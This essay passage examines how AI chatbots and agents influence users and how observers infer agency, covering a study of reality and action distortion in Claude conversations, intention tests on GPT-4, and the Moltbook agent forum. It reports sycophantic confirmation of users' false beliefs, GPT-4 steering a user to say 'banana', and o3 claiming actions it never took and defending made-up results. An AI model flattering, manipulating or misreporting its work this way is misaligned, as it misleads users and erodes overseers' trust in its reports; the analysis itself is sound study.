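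They therefore mostly measured the potential for distortion. The main sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot site. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion and for four factors that might make it more likely, including the user's vulnerability. To keep the conversations private, the researchers worked from these ratings and from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

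Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues estimate that, at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

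The most common form of action distortion was complete scripting. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest, and Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis, and how many hours to wait before sending them. Users appeared to send these messages with little or no change, then came back for the next one. A summary of about 50 cases describes people who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and who said things like "it wasn't me".

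In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got more approval than average. Approval was above average even where the user had visibly taken on a false belief. It was well below average where a distorted action or value judgment had actually occurred, partly because the signs used to identify those distortions often include regret.

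In the study, Claude Opus 4.5's severity ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and rating a moderate case as severe counts as agreement. The researchers saw each conversation on its own, so they usually couldn't tell whether a user acted on the advice or what happened next. They found signs that distortion had actually occurred, for reality in 0.048% of conversations and for action in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably a lower bound, because someone who regrets a message may never come back to say so.

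They also can't explain why the problem seems to be growing. Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise was spread over several months, so the releases alone don't seem to explain it. An increase in conversations about risky topics can't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

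### The user who asks to be told what to do

Many of these users would say they were in charge the whole time. They started the conversation, chose the question, and could have ignored the answer. Some asked Claude to "command" or "discipline" them, which is itself an instruction. A user can let Claude decide how to reach a goal and still be the one who chooses the goal.

Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They don't consider deference a problem in itself, since children defer to parents and some adults choose relationships in which they give up authority. They argue that deference disempowers someone only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions that go against her values. They also say that disempowerment concerns what happens to a person, not what she can do; the person with the misleading public comment, for example, never lost the ability to write her own.

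The objection and the study partly address different questions, since the objection is about what the user could do and the study is about how things turn out for her. If control is an ability, the objection addresses the right question, but it still has to establish what she would have done with a bad draft. Suppose Claude had written a message that was colder than she wanted. If she would have noticed and changed it, she controlled the tone, even if she never had to change a word. If she would have answered "perfect" anyway, she controlled only whether a message went out, and in Barry's terms her good messages were luck. Most transcripts can't distinguish these cases, because a user who would have corrected a bad draft also says "perfect" to a good one.

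The people who regretted their messages did have a standard of their own, but they applied it too late. Some users surely learn from sending one bad message and read the next draft more carefully. But it's not clear that asking AI for advice serves people well in general. Sharma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), whose title reports that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that it doesn't improve their well-being.

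The objection is weakest when the user's beliefs have changed. A passenger can redirect a taxi because she can see the street. Someone Claude has helped convince that her colleagues are spying on her can still close the chat window, but the conversation has removed her reason to. Most users who had visibly adopted distorted beliefs continued to express those beliefs rather than regret.

### A writing assistant with opinions

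A writing assistant takes over a smaller part of the action, perhaps only the next half-sentence, but it can still influence what people write. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), *Co-writing with opinionated language models affects users' views*, working with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions in the finished texts. Sharma and colleagues cite this experiment and count the shift as action distortion.

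An assistant's suggestions can change a writer's text without changing her view. She may accept a suggested sentence simply because it saves typing. Someone has to ask her separately whether her view has changed, and ask what she thinks the assistant was doing to find out whether she noticed its influence.

The rubber bands suggest why she might not notice. The subject can draw two kangaroos without meaning to because he controls the knot, not the shape his hand traces. Similarly, a writer may be controlling whether the paragraph reads well and is finished. If each suggestion helps with both, she has no error to correct, and the opinion in the paragraph can drift. If this is right, a writer who cares a great deal about the opinion should be much harder to shift, because she is controlling it too.

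### When the user's own ideas come back

Users can also steer the chatbot, and may not realise they are doing it. Sharma and colleagues found that potential reality distortion came mostly from Claude agreeing with what users already believed, and less often from outright invention. Users typically brought a suspicion or a claim about themselves, asked for confirmation, got it in emphatic terms ("CONFIRMED"), and built on it. In most of these groups of conversations, the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

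In one group, users claimed to be time-travellers or divine beings. They treated each time the chatbot agreed as independent confirmation, and often cited other chatbots that had also agreed. In another group, about medical and scientific claims, Claude was cautious at first but dropped its caution after users pushed back. Those users had steered Claude to their own view and then took its answer as evidence for it.

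A little probability shows how far this can go. Confirmation is evidence only to the extent that it is likelier when the claim is true:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{false})}.$$

Suppose a user gives her suspicion a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. She assumes the chatbot agrees with 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so each agreement multiplies her odds by 4. After three agreements, which she treats as independent, her odds are 64 to 9 and she is 88% sure. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not her suspicion was true, the multiplier is 1 and she should still be at 10%.

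Talking to a flattering AI about a real conflict with another person can also make people less willing to repair it, according to an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2025) that Sharma and colleagues cite.

When a chatbot tends to agree with its user, the two can strongly influence each other without either controlling the result. The user largely controls what the chatbot agrees with, but not where her beliefs end up, because she isn't comparing them with anything that could correct them. The chatbot may not be aiming at any particular belief either. Each round of the conversation can enlarge an error from the round before, whereas a thermostat's feedback shrinks errors.

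Users as a group also influence chatbots through their ratings, which developers can use in training. Users approve of conversations with potential for distortion, so training on their approval might produce more of them. To test part of this, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts likely to draw disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then selected among the answers using a preference model (a program trained to predict which answers people prefer) that had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting more strongly for answers the model scored highly made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. So this preference model didn't pass on the full bias in the ratings, but it didn't correct the problem either.

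To find out who is leading a particular conversation, researchers would have to intervene on each side separately. They can easily restart the chatbot from the same point with a different message, but they can't restart the user. For users, they can only assign different replies at random to many people and compare what those people believe or do afterwards. Sharma and colleagues list randomised trials among the work still to be done.

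Even good measurements of influence would need careful interpretation, because averages can hide the direction of influence. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) measures influence in both directions between a simulated agent and its surroundings by flipping one part at a time. Its summary score for two-way influence is the same whether the agent influences its surroundings in half of all situations and the surroundings influence the agent in the other half, or each influences the other at half strength in every situation. In the same way, if half of a chatbot's users led it and half followed it, the average would look like a conversation between equals. The paper also constructs pairs of controllers that transmit exactly the same amount of information, though one succeeds at its task and the other fails. Similarly,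 a thermostat with crossed wires responds to temperature as reliably as a normal one, but heats the room when it is already too hot.

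## Inferring agency from behaviour

People often say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, but hardly any of them mean it literally. Such language is harder to dismiss when an AI agent restarts a server, reads the log and tries a different command, because the agent seems to be pursuing a goal. Agency doesn't establish control, since a stowaway has agency but doesn't control the ship. Even so, someone who sees an AI agent as pursuing a goal will readily believe that it is also in control. Agency itself needs evidence too, and behaviour is usually the only evidence available.

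### The intentional stance

Dennett treated talk of goals and beliefs as one of three methods of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer predicts its behaviour from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, she predicts it from what the thing was built to do. She can expect an alarm clock to ring at seven, for example, without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, she assumes the thing has goals and beliefs and works out what a rational agent with them would do.

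Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare three of Dennett's examples. "It wants to reach the ground" predicts that a thrown stone will come down but not that it will follow a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict both. The intentional stance works much better for a program that plays the board game go. The network that picks moves in AlphaGo can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat falls in between, because "heat when the room is below the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple.

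### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They call a system a device when they describe it by a rule that leads from inputs to outputs, and an agent when they describe it by a goal it pursues. Any system can have both descriptions, so the question is which predicts its behaviour better. Let $M_d$ be the probability that the device descriptions, averaged together, gave to the moves the system actually made, and let $M_g$ be the same for the agent descriptions. If $p$ is the observer's prior, meaning how probable she thought it was that the system was an agent before she watched it, Bayes' rule gives

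$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{p\,M_g}{p\,M_g + (1-p)\,M_d}.$$

Orseau and colleagues set $p$ to ½, so it cancels out.

One test of the formula used a yellow triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device description was a table of reflexes that gave a move for each of 24 situations, defined by what was in front of the triangle and which way it had last moved. Each agent description had the triangle heading for one of the balloons and usually taking a best step towards it. When the triangle ran in circles, the formula overwhelmingly favoured the device description. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 940 times as probable on the agent description as on the device description. When it took a roundabout route to the blue balloon, using 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, the formula favoured the agent description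 by about 98,000 to 1. The roundabout route was stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, probably because it was longer and the blue balloon was hard to reach by accident.

The prior decides the verdict when neither description predicts much better than the other. In one run, the triangle chose each of 100 moves at random, and the device description made those moves 11.8 times as probable as the agent description did. With an even prior,

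$$P(\text{agent}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 11.8} = 0.08,$$

so the observer is 92% sure that the triangle is a device. Suppose a second observer has reason to think that 95% of the triangles in this game are goal-seeking programs. Her answer is

$$P(\text{agent}) = \frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.05 \times 11.8} = 0.62.$$

They have watched the same 100 moves. Neither description fit the walk well. Guessing each move at random would have predicted it about 20 times better than the device description did. But the formula divides all the probability between agent and device, however badly both fit.

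The set of goals the observer considers can affect the result far more than $p$ does. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When the observer considered only agents that kept a single goal, the comparison favoured the device description by about $10^{12}$ to 1. Allowing agents to switch goals occasionally reversed the result, favouring the agent description by about $7 \times 10^{14}$ to 1. An observer of a language model whose goal drifts would also have to decide whether to allow goal switching. Similarly, a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, but avoiding walls was not among the four goals considered.

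Adding more goals to the list doesn't solve the problem, because any behaviour fits some goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved that every system behaves as an ideal agent would, given some combination of a goal and beliefs. If the system doesn't act at random, they can even find a combination for which no other behaviour would be as good. In that combination, the system believes that any move other than the one it makes would end all hope of success. They describe this as a challenge for tests like the one in *Agents and Devices*. A Bayesian can reply that such a contrived belief deserves a tiny prior. That seems right, but the test's result then depends mostly on the prior.

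Device descriptions are just as flexible as agent descriptions. If devices include every possible computer program, some of them simulate a goal-seeking agent step by step. A device description therefore never needs to be longer than an agent description by more than the length of the simulator. Orseau and colleagues propose giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run, which reduces the problem, but the verdict still depends partly on the observer.

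### Four choices behind a verdict

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no one can measure agency, a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, without first making some choices. An observer has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and what counts as the cause of its actions, as pursuing a goal and as adapting. They call a set of these choices a reference frame. The agent that tidies a firm's customer list shows how much the frame can matter.

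The boundary could enclose only the language model, which receives and returns text and deletes nothing itself. If the boundary also includes the tools, the 400 deletions are the system's own actions. The operator's written instructions, known as the prompt, could be treated as an input from outside the boundary, like the setting on a thermostat's dial, or as part of the system, which then already has the goal of removing duplicates. If the boundary includes the operator, the agent is the firm and the model is one of its instruments. Abel and colleagues borrow a simpler case from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a man's stick may count as part of him or as part of the world, depending on how he is using it.

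On causes, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues (2023), who concluded that finding an agent in a causal model depends on which variables the model contains. An observer who records only the AI's commands and the state of the list will trace every deletion to the AI. An observer who also records the prompts might notice that the same AI deletes duplicates for one firm and merges them for another. She will trace that difference to the operators, and may reach a different verdict on who ran the agent.

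Attributing goals to a system requires some principle that excludes trivial ones, since even a rock could be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Everything the system did fits both "produce likely text", a natural description of the model alone, and "shorten the list", a natural description of the model with its prompt and tools. Whether the system adapts is also hard to settle. A firm normally uses a model whose training has finished, so the same text always leads to the same probabilities for the next word, and in that sense nothing adapts. But if an error message counts as experience, the system adapts every time it reads one and tries another command.

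Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. But a property can depend on a frame and still be objective. A seated passenger is motionless relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both are facts. The account of agency is weaker than the physics, though, because physicists have exact rules for converting one speed into the other, while Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically and acknowledge that they offer no formal proof. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. A firm that wants to stop losing customers from its list has a good reason to prefer a frame that includes the prompt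 and the tools, because it can change both.

### The case against relying on behaviour

Suppose an observer has settled on a frame. Kagan and colleagues argue that behaviour alone still can't tell her whether the system is an agent, because of what circumstances and mechanisms can conceal. With a further premise about the limits of any record, the argument runs:

1. Circumstances can prevent a system from doing what it is able to do.
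2. Systems with different mechanisms can behave in the same way.
3. Any record of behaviour covers a limited number of conditions and leaves the others untested.
4. So a system that has some capacity and a system that lacks it can produce the same record.

Kagan and colleagues illustrate the role of circumstances with the best poker player at the table, who may still lose because of the cards. Likewise, an AI agent that never deletes anything may be cautious, or it may lack permission to delete. Concluding from its behaviour that it can't delete is the exercise fallacy, and concluding that it is cautious is no better justified.

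*Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) describes a study of simulated walking robots in which Raffin and colleagues (2023) compared a simple oscillator with controllers that had learned to walk. The oscillator moves the legs in a fixed rhythm and ignores the robot's sensors, yet it was competitive on the usual benchmarks. By Powers's standard, a device that uses no sensor isn't controlling anything, so good scores went both to systems that respond to feedback and to one that doesn't. Two arrangements of control that produce the same visible behaviour are observationally equivalent.

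The triangle's random walk shows how much a record of behaviour can leave out. Over 100 steps, the triangle encountered only 8 of the 24 situations in the reflex tables, and it never faced a balloon. An observer who somehow knew the correct reflex for all 8 would still have to choose among $4^{16}$ complete tables, or about 4.3 billion, because each of the 16 remaining situations could call for any of four moves.

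Kagan and colleagues conclude that researchers should also examine how a system processes information. They propose three classes: systems that merely react, systems that have a memory but follow fixed rules, and systems whose own activity changes their rules. They consider membership of the third class necessary but not sufficient for agency. This is a reasonable criterion, but the observer still has to choose whether to count a language model's growing text as memory or as a change in its rules, which is much the same question as whether the model adapts. Thermostats are also hard to classify. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in the class that merely reacts and "bang-bang" thermostats in the class with memory, although engineers use "bang-bang" to mean switching fully on or off.

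### Guaranteeing the outcome

A behaviourist can accept all of these premises and reply that the observations were too limited. A tester can choose the conditions instead of taking whatever comes along. In the video game CoinRun, for example, a character runs through a level to collect a coin, normally at the far right. A trained program that always gets the coin may be aiming for the coin or for the right-hand end, and more games of the same kind won't show which. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the character, the program ignored it and carried on to the end. Another program, trained with coins in many places, took the coin and no longer headed for the end.

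*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention using this kind of test. An agent intended to cause an outcome by its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

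This becomes a test if the tester guarantees the outcome and watches whether the behaviour changes. It is nearly the reverse of Powers's test for the controlled variable, in which the tester disturbs the outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that their test gives the right answer for an agent that always does what is best for it, whatever the tester changes, and that abandons its usual behaviour whenever something else is just as good. If such an agent changes its behaviour once the outcome is guaranteed, the old behaviour is no longer better than the new one. Only the guarantee has changed, so securing that outcome was part of the reason for the old behaviour.

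Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They instructed it to make a user say "banana" once, and the user asked what to have for breakfast. GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed, but if the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting. By the definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple". These were single conversations chosen as demonstrations, so they don't show how consistently GPT-4 behaves this way.

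One result shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked it to, but refused when she added that she already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach her, because its behaviour changed once her knowledge was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the text with an explosive until the user named it. Or it may have made the connection from the start, and the new wording made it weigh harmlessness more heavily against helpfulness. Either way, the added sentence was meant only to guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4, but it changed something else as well. This can happen whenever a tester intervenes on a language model by adding text.

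The test also counts more things as intention than most people would. A thermostat leaves the furnace off if a wood stove is keeping the room warm, so by this test it intends to warm the room when it turns the furnace on. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it fits better the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

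Cherep and colleagues want tests of this sort to become a routine part of evaluating AI agents. They state the problem in terms of identification. Let $M$ be a score, such as whether the agent completed its task, and let $\varphi$ be a property that someone cares about, such as the agent's strategy. If two agents $A$ and $B$ have

$$M(A) = M(B) \quad \text{but} \quad \varphi(A) \neq \varphi(B),$$

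then the score doesn't identify the property, and a good behavioural test is one whose result differs whenever $\varphi$ does. In one of their examples, two customer-service agents both leave customers satisfied, but one works through each complaint and the other immediately offers a refund. A tester can send in complaints of increasing difficulty and count the exchanges. If the number doesn't change, the agent is probably following a script.

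Cherep and colleagues ran a test of this kind on shopping agents by intercepting web pages and altering the prices, ratings and other cues the agents saw. The agents were far more sensitive to these cues than human shoppers. A list of their purchases would not have revealed this sensitivity, since a sensible shopper might have bought the same things.

The behaviourist's reply deals well with hidden capacities and untested conditions, because both are reasons to run another test, such as giving the agent permission to delete or putting a balloon in front of the triangle. It deals less well with differences in mechanism, because a behavioural test can tell two mechanisms apart only under a condition where they behave differently. In the walking robots, for example, sensor noise made the learned controllers much worse and left the oscillator unaffected. If two mechanisms would behave identically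 under every condition, the difference between them hardly matters for questions about control, because the two systems could bring about exactly the same things, but it may well matter for agency. McGregor and colleagues assume an observer who knows how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs, and even this observer can generally find many combinations of goals and beliefs that fit its behaviour.

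Nobody can test every condition, which is a good reason to look inside the system too. Cherep and colleagues see such work as complementary to theirs, because researchers can use a behavioural test to find a pattern and then study the network to learn what produces it.

### Reports of actions that never happened

An agent's reports of what it did are weaker evidence than its actions or their effects. If an agent runs a delete command and the list gets shorter, we can inspect both the log entry and the list. But an agent can write "I deleted the duplicates" without having changed the list. The model only has to be likely to produce that sentence at that point in the conversation, which it can be because people tend to write it after finishing such a job.

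In 2025 Transluce, a non-profit AI research organisation, found that OpenAI's model o3 claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. According to the news site Futurism, o3 also defended made-up results when users questioned them, and claimed to have done the computations on an external MacBook Pro and copied the output into ChatGPT. The laptop claim is easy to reject because a language model has no laptop, but ordinary claims are harder to judge. OpenAI designed o3 to work with tools, including Python, so "I ran the code" may be true when the model has that tool and false when it doesn't, and the wording is the same in both cases.

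A false report doesn't show what caused it either. In their discussion of the smaller o3-mini, Halstead and Westover note that models sometimes claim to have completed tasks they can't do. This could be an honest error, a habit of telling users what they want to hear, or deliberate deception. They argue that o3-mini's chain of thought, the working text it writes before answering, often shows that the deception is intentional. That text is better evidence than the answer because the model doesn't write it for the user. But it is still the model's own account of itself, and Cherep and colleagues cite research by Matton and colleagues (2025) showing that models' plausible explanations may not reflect how they reached their answers.

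OpenAI has since withdrawn o3. When the company released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 2.1% of the new model's reasoning answers were deceptive, compared with 4.8% of o3's, in conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. The lower rate also makes each false report harder to spot, because users who rarely find one have less reason to check.

A tester can treat a model's claim to have run code as behaviour and test whether it depends on having the tool to run it. She gives the model the same task many times, half the time with the Python tool and half without, and counts how often it claims to have run the code. If it makes the claim 90% of the time with the tool and 2% without, the claim is fairly good evidence that it ran the code. If the rate is 90% either way, the claim is no evidence, and she will have to look at the log.

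## Telling autonomous AI agents from human-directed ones

In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who can't speak, and the two type together. The method spread from Australia to the United States around 1990. Helpers reported that people whom everyone had thought profoundly disabled were writing full sentences, and some of the typed messages accused parents of abuse. The helpers sincerely believed the words came from the disabled people. An onlooker couldn't tell whether they were right, because steadying someone's hand looks much like choosing the letters for them.

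Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*, tested whether typed answers came from the typist or the helper by controlling what each person knew. They showed pictures of familiar objects to 12 people with autism and asked them to type the names with the support of nine helpers. When helper and typist saw the same picture, a correct answer could have come from either. When they saw different pictures, the typed answers matched the helper's picture and never the typist's. When only the typist saw a picture, nobody typed its name.

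The psychologist Daniel Wegner explained in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002) how the helpers could fail to notice. On his account, people feel that an action is their own when a fitting thought comes just before it and nothing else seems to have caused it. A helper had the fitting thought, but the person whose hand was moving also seemed to be a cause, so she credited that person. In *Clever Hands* (2003), Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow produced the same error in volunteers, who rested their fingers on a partner's and tried to sense the partner's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers got easy questions right far more often than chance and gave the partner some of the credit, although the partner hadn't heard the questions.

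An account run by an AI agent raises the same problem, since the words may come from the program or from the person behind it. In early 2026, many people had to guess which, without anything like the picture test to help them.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026 for AI agents only. People could watch but were not supposed to post. Within days, accounts were debating whether they were conscious, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". According to *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), Meta bought the site on 10 March.

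*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) collects early reasons to doubt that the agents on Moltbook were autonomous. The security firm Wiz found the site's database unprotected, and the data showed that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million registered agents. Reporters at 404 Media found that the same flaw let anyone post as any agent. The Network Contagion Research Institute examined about 47,000 posts and judged it "fundamentally ambiguous" whether people or programs had written them.

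Li thought the timing of posts could show whether an agent was acting on its own or at its owner's direction. Most agents on the site used OpenClaw, a free program for running agents on the owner's computer. OpenClaw activates the agent on a schedule, called a heartbeat, and the agent then checks the forum and decides whether to post. An agent acting on its own should therefore post at fairly even intervals, and instructions from its owner should make the timing less regular.

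To measure evenness, Li used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}.$$

Suppose one account's gaps between posts are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours. The mean is 4.0 hours and the standard deviation is 0.07, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.02. Another account's gaps are 0.1, 20, 0.5 and 3.4 hours. The mean is 6.0 and the standard deviation is 8.2, so the coefficient is about 1.4. Dividing by the mean makes an account that posts hourly comparable with one that posts daily.

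Li collected 226,938 posts from the first two weeks and classified accounts with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between. Another 46,094 accounts had posted too little to classify.

### The shutdown

Those labels need checking against something other than timing, and the security breach seemed to make that possible. It forced Moltbook offline on 31 January, for 44 hours according to Li. When the site came back, all the agents' login credentials had been reset, and owners had to restore them by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this to confirm that the timing classes reflect how much an account depends on a person.

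The figures don't fit together well. An overall share of 36.9% is hard to square with the 54.8% that the same study classes as irregular. The times it gives for the start and end of the shutdown are about 68 hours apart. More seriously, Li also writes that the heartbeat-driven agents came back before the human operators did, and treats this as support as well. A check that would count as passed whichever group returned first isn't much of a check. (The author's note explains that the work took under three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools, and may contain errors.)

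Even with clean figures, the shutdown would have tested how attentive the owners were, not whether they wrote their agents' posts. If every agent needed its owner to log it in again, the first accounts to return were those with attentive owners. An attentive owner may be writing the posts, or may just have noticed that the site was back up.

### How an unattended agent can look human

An agent can keep a perfect schedule and still post irregularly, because it doesn't post every time it wakes. If it posts at each check with probability $p$, regardless of what it did before, the gaps between posts have a coefficient of

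$$\text{CoV} = \sqrt{1-p}.$$

An agent that posts at nine checks out of ten scores 0.32, and one that posts at half of them scores 0.71, which is outside the autonomous range. Li assumed that checks were at least four hours apart, but *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw's heartbeat fires every 30 minutes by default, or 48 times a day. The accounts that Li called human-influenced posted a median of five times a day, or at about one check in ten. An agent posting at that rate without any human involvement would score 0.95, just short of the human-influenced range.

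One long interruption is enough to push a regular agent over the threshold. If an agent posts exactly every four hours and one of its 20 gaps is the 44-hour shutdown, its mean gap rises to 6 hours, the standard deviation is 8.7 hours, and the coefficient of variation is 1.45. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the shutdown. Just after the restart, from 3 to 6 February, 47.9% of active accounts looked autonomous, and from 7 to 10 February 39.3% did, compared with 15.3% over the whole fortnight. The shutdown can't explain all of the irregularity, since most posts from 30 January to 2 February came before it and only 9.2% of accounts looked autonomous in that period. Still, many of the 54.8% may be ordinary agents that stopped posting for a while.

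Many other things can make an agent's timing irregular without a person directing what it writes. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, lists replies triggered by a mention, limits on how often a program may contact the site, a laptop that shuts down, and an owner who runs out of paid usage. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents that the researchers ran themselves, so it is known how they were directed. The agents woke every 20 minutes and followed a fixed list of steps, but when the site's limits interrupted a session, the researchers restarted it by hand. These restarts disturbed the timing, but the researchers didn't choose any of the agents' words.

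The inference can fail badly for the busiest accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still running near the end of their 40 days of data. One of them had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than anyone can type. This isn't a direct retest of Li's work, because they also counted comments, which Li had left out since agents make them in reaction to others. The result does show that a burst of activity followed by silence may come from a program.

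Regular timing can show that a program is doing the posting, but the program may be posting exactly what its owner wrote for it. Lewis therefore overstates the value of regular timing in concluding that it can settle whether an agent is autonomous, while irregular timing is only evidence. In Li's data, four accounts produced 32% of the comments collected in the first ten days, often commenting on the same post within seconds of each other. Li attributes all four to one person running a script. If Li is right, that person had full control of these fully automated accounts.

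Later researchers have claimed less. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets, borrows the coefficient but claims only to detect "automation-consistent behavior". Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, used signs of automation only to check that human-controlled "puppet" accounts didn't explain one of their findings about Moltbook agents. Other researchers left the question open. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), for example, acknowledges that nobody had checked whether its accounts were non-human.

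### What the posts said

Li also checked whether the text of the posts supported the timing classes. A program scored each post for promotional language, phrases that suggest a completed assignment, and strained talk about being an AI, all of which might indicate that a person was giving orders. The scores had no clear relation to the timing classes (P = 0.20). If text and timing were unrelated, chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong one time in five.

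Li concedes that irregular accounts don't use more of the suspicious language. This weakens the validation, because two imperfect signs of human direction should tend to agree. If they had, each measure would have lent the other some support. Without that agreement, the shutdown is Li's main evidence.

The same result suggests that text is a poor guide to who is in control. An owner can order a thoughtful post, and an agent can produce an advertisement on schedule. But this conclusion assumes that the timing classes are roughly right. If they are mostly noise, text would not correlate with them even if it did show who was in control. Facilitated communication is better evidence, because a controlled test established who the author was, and people who had read the messages for months had been wrong.

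Li does find some differences in content. Groups of similar posts dominated by irregular accounts contained more spam and scored 2.8 out of 5 for natural expression, compared with 4.1 for groups dominated by regular accounts. These differences are hard to reconcile with the first result. Spam is also as likely to indicate a script as a person.

The study's best-known claim is that people were behind the posts that made headlines. Li traced six viral themes to the first account that raised each one. Three of those accounts had irregular timing, one fell in the middle range, and two had no usable timing record, so none was clearly autonomous. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 15.3% of all accounts counted as autonomous. Four accounts picked at random would have about a 51% chance ($0.847^4$) of including no autonomous ones.

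The other evidence for the claim is that the themes faded after the restart, when owners had to set their agents up again. Posts against humanity fell most, from 0.43% of all posts to 0.06%. But talk of "my human" also fell by a factor of nearly four, and Li attributes that phrase to the site's own instructions to agents. Themes can fade for several reasons, including loss of novelty. People may well have staged much of what went viral, since it was easy to do, but the timing data add little evidence that they did.

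### Owners who influence without writing

Sorting accounts into autonomous and human-influenced also leaves out the most common arrangement, in which the owner shapes the agent and the agent writes the posts. Luo and colleagues matched 10,659 agents with their owners' accounts on X and compared them on 43 features, such as topics, moral vocabulary, mood and sentence length. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled other users, even when their public profiles were blank, which suggests that they had picked up a good deal from their owners' files and conversations. Some of the resemblance could come from owners who wrote the posts themselves. Any other resemblance is a clear case of influence without control, because an owner whose agent picks up his pessimism didn't choose any particular gloomy post.

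OpenClaw owners can also deliberately shape an agent through text files that it reads each time it wakes. One of these, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners use these files to determine what an agent believes and which topics it takes up, though some leave it a lot of latitude. The site's public profiles give outsiders little help in judging how much latitude an agent has. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely posts matched the interests declared in agents' profiles, using a threshold that 5% of randomly paired posts and profiles would pass. Only 5.83% of the real posts passed. The private files may predict posts much better, but outsiders can't read them.

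Researchers can also ask the owners. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel et al., 2026) surveyed 53 of them. Fifty had changed their agent's setup, and about two-thirds of the group did so at least weekly. In separate interviews, one owner described widening his agent's subject from food prices to finance because it kept responding to the same things. Another "didn't really care too much about what it was saying" as long as it earned points and wasn't flagged as spam. The survey covered only owners of unusually distinctive agents, who probably intervene more than most.

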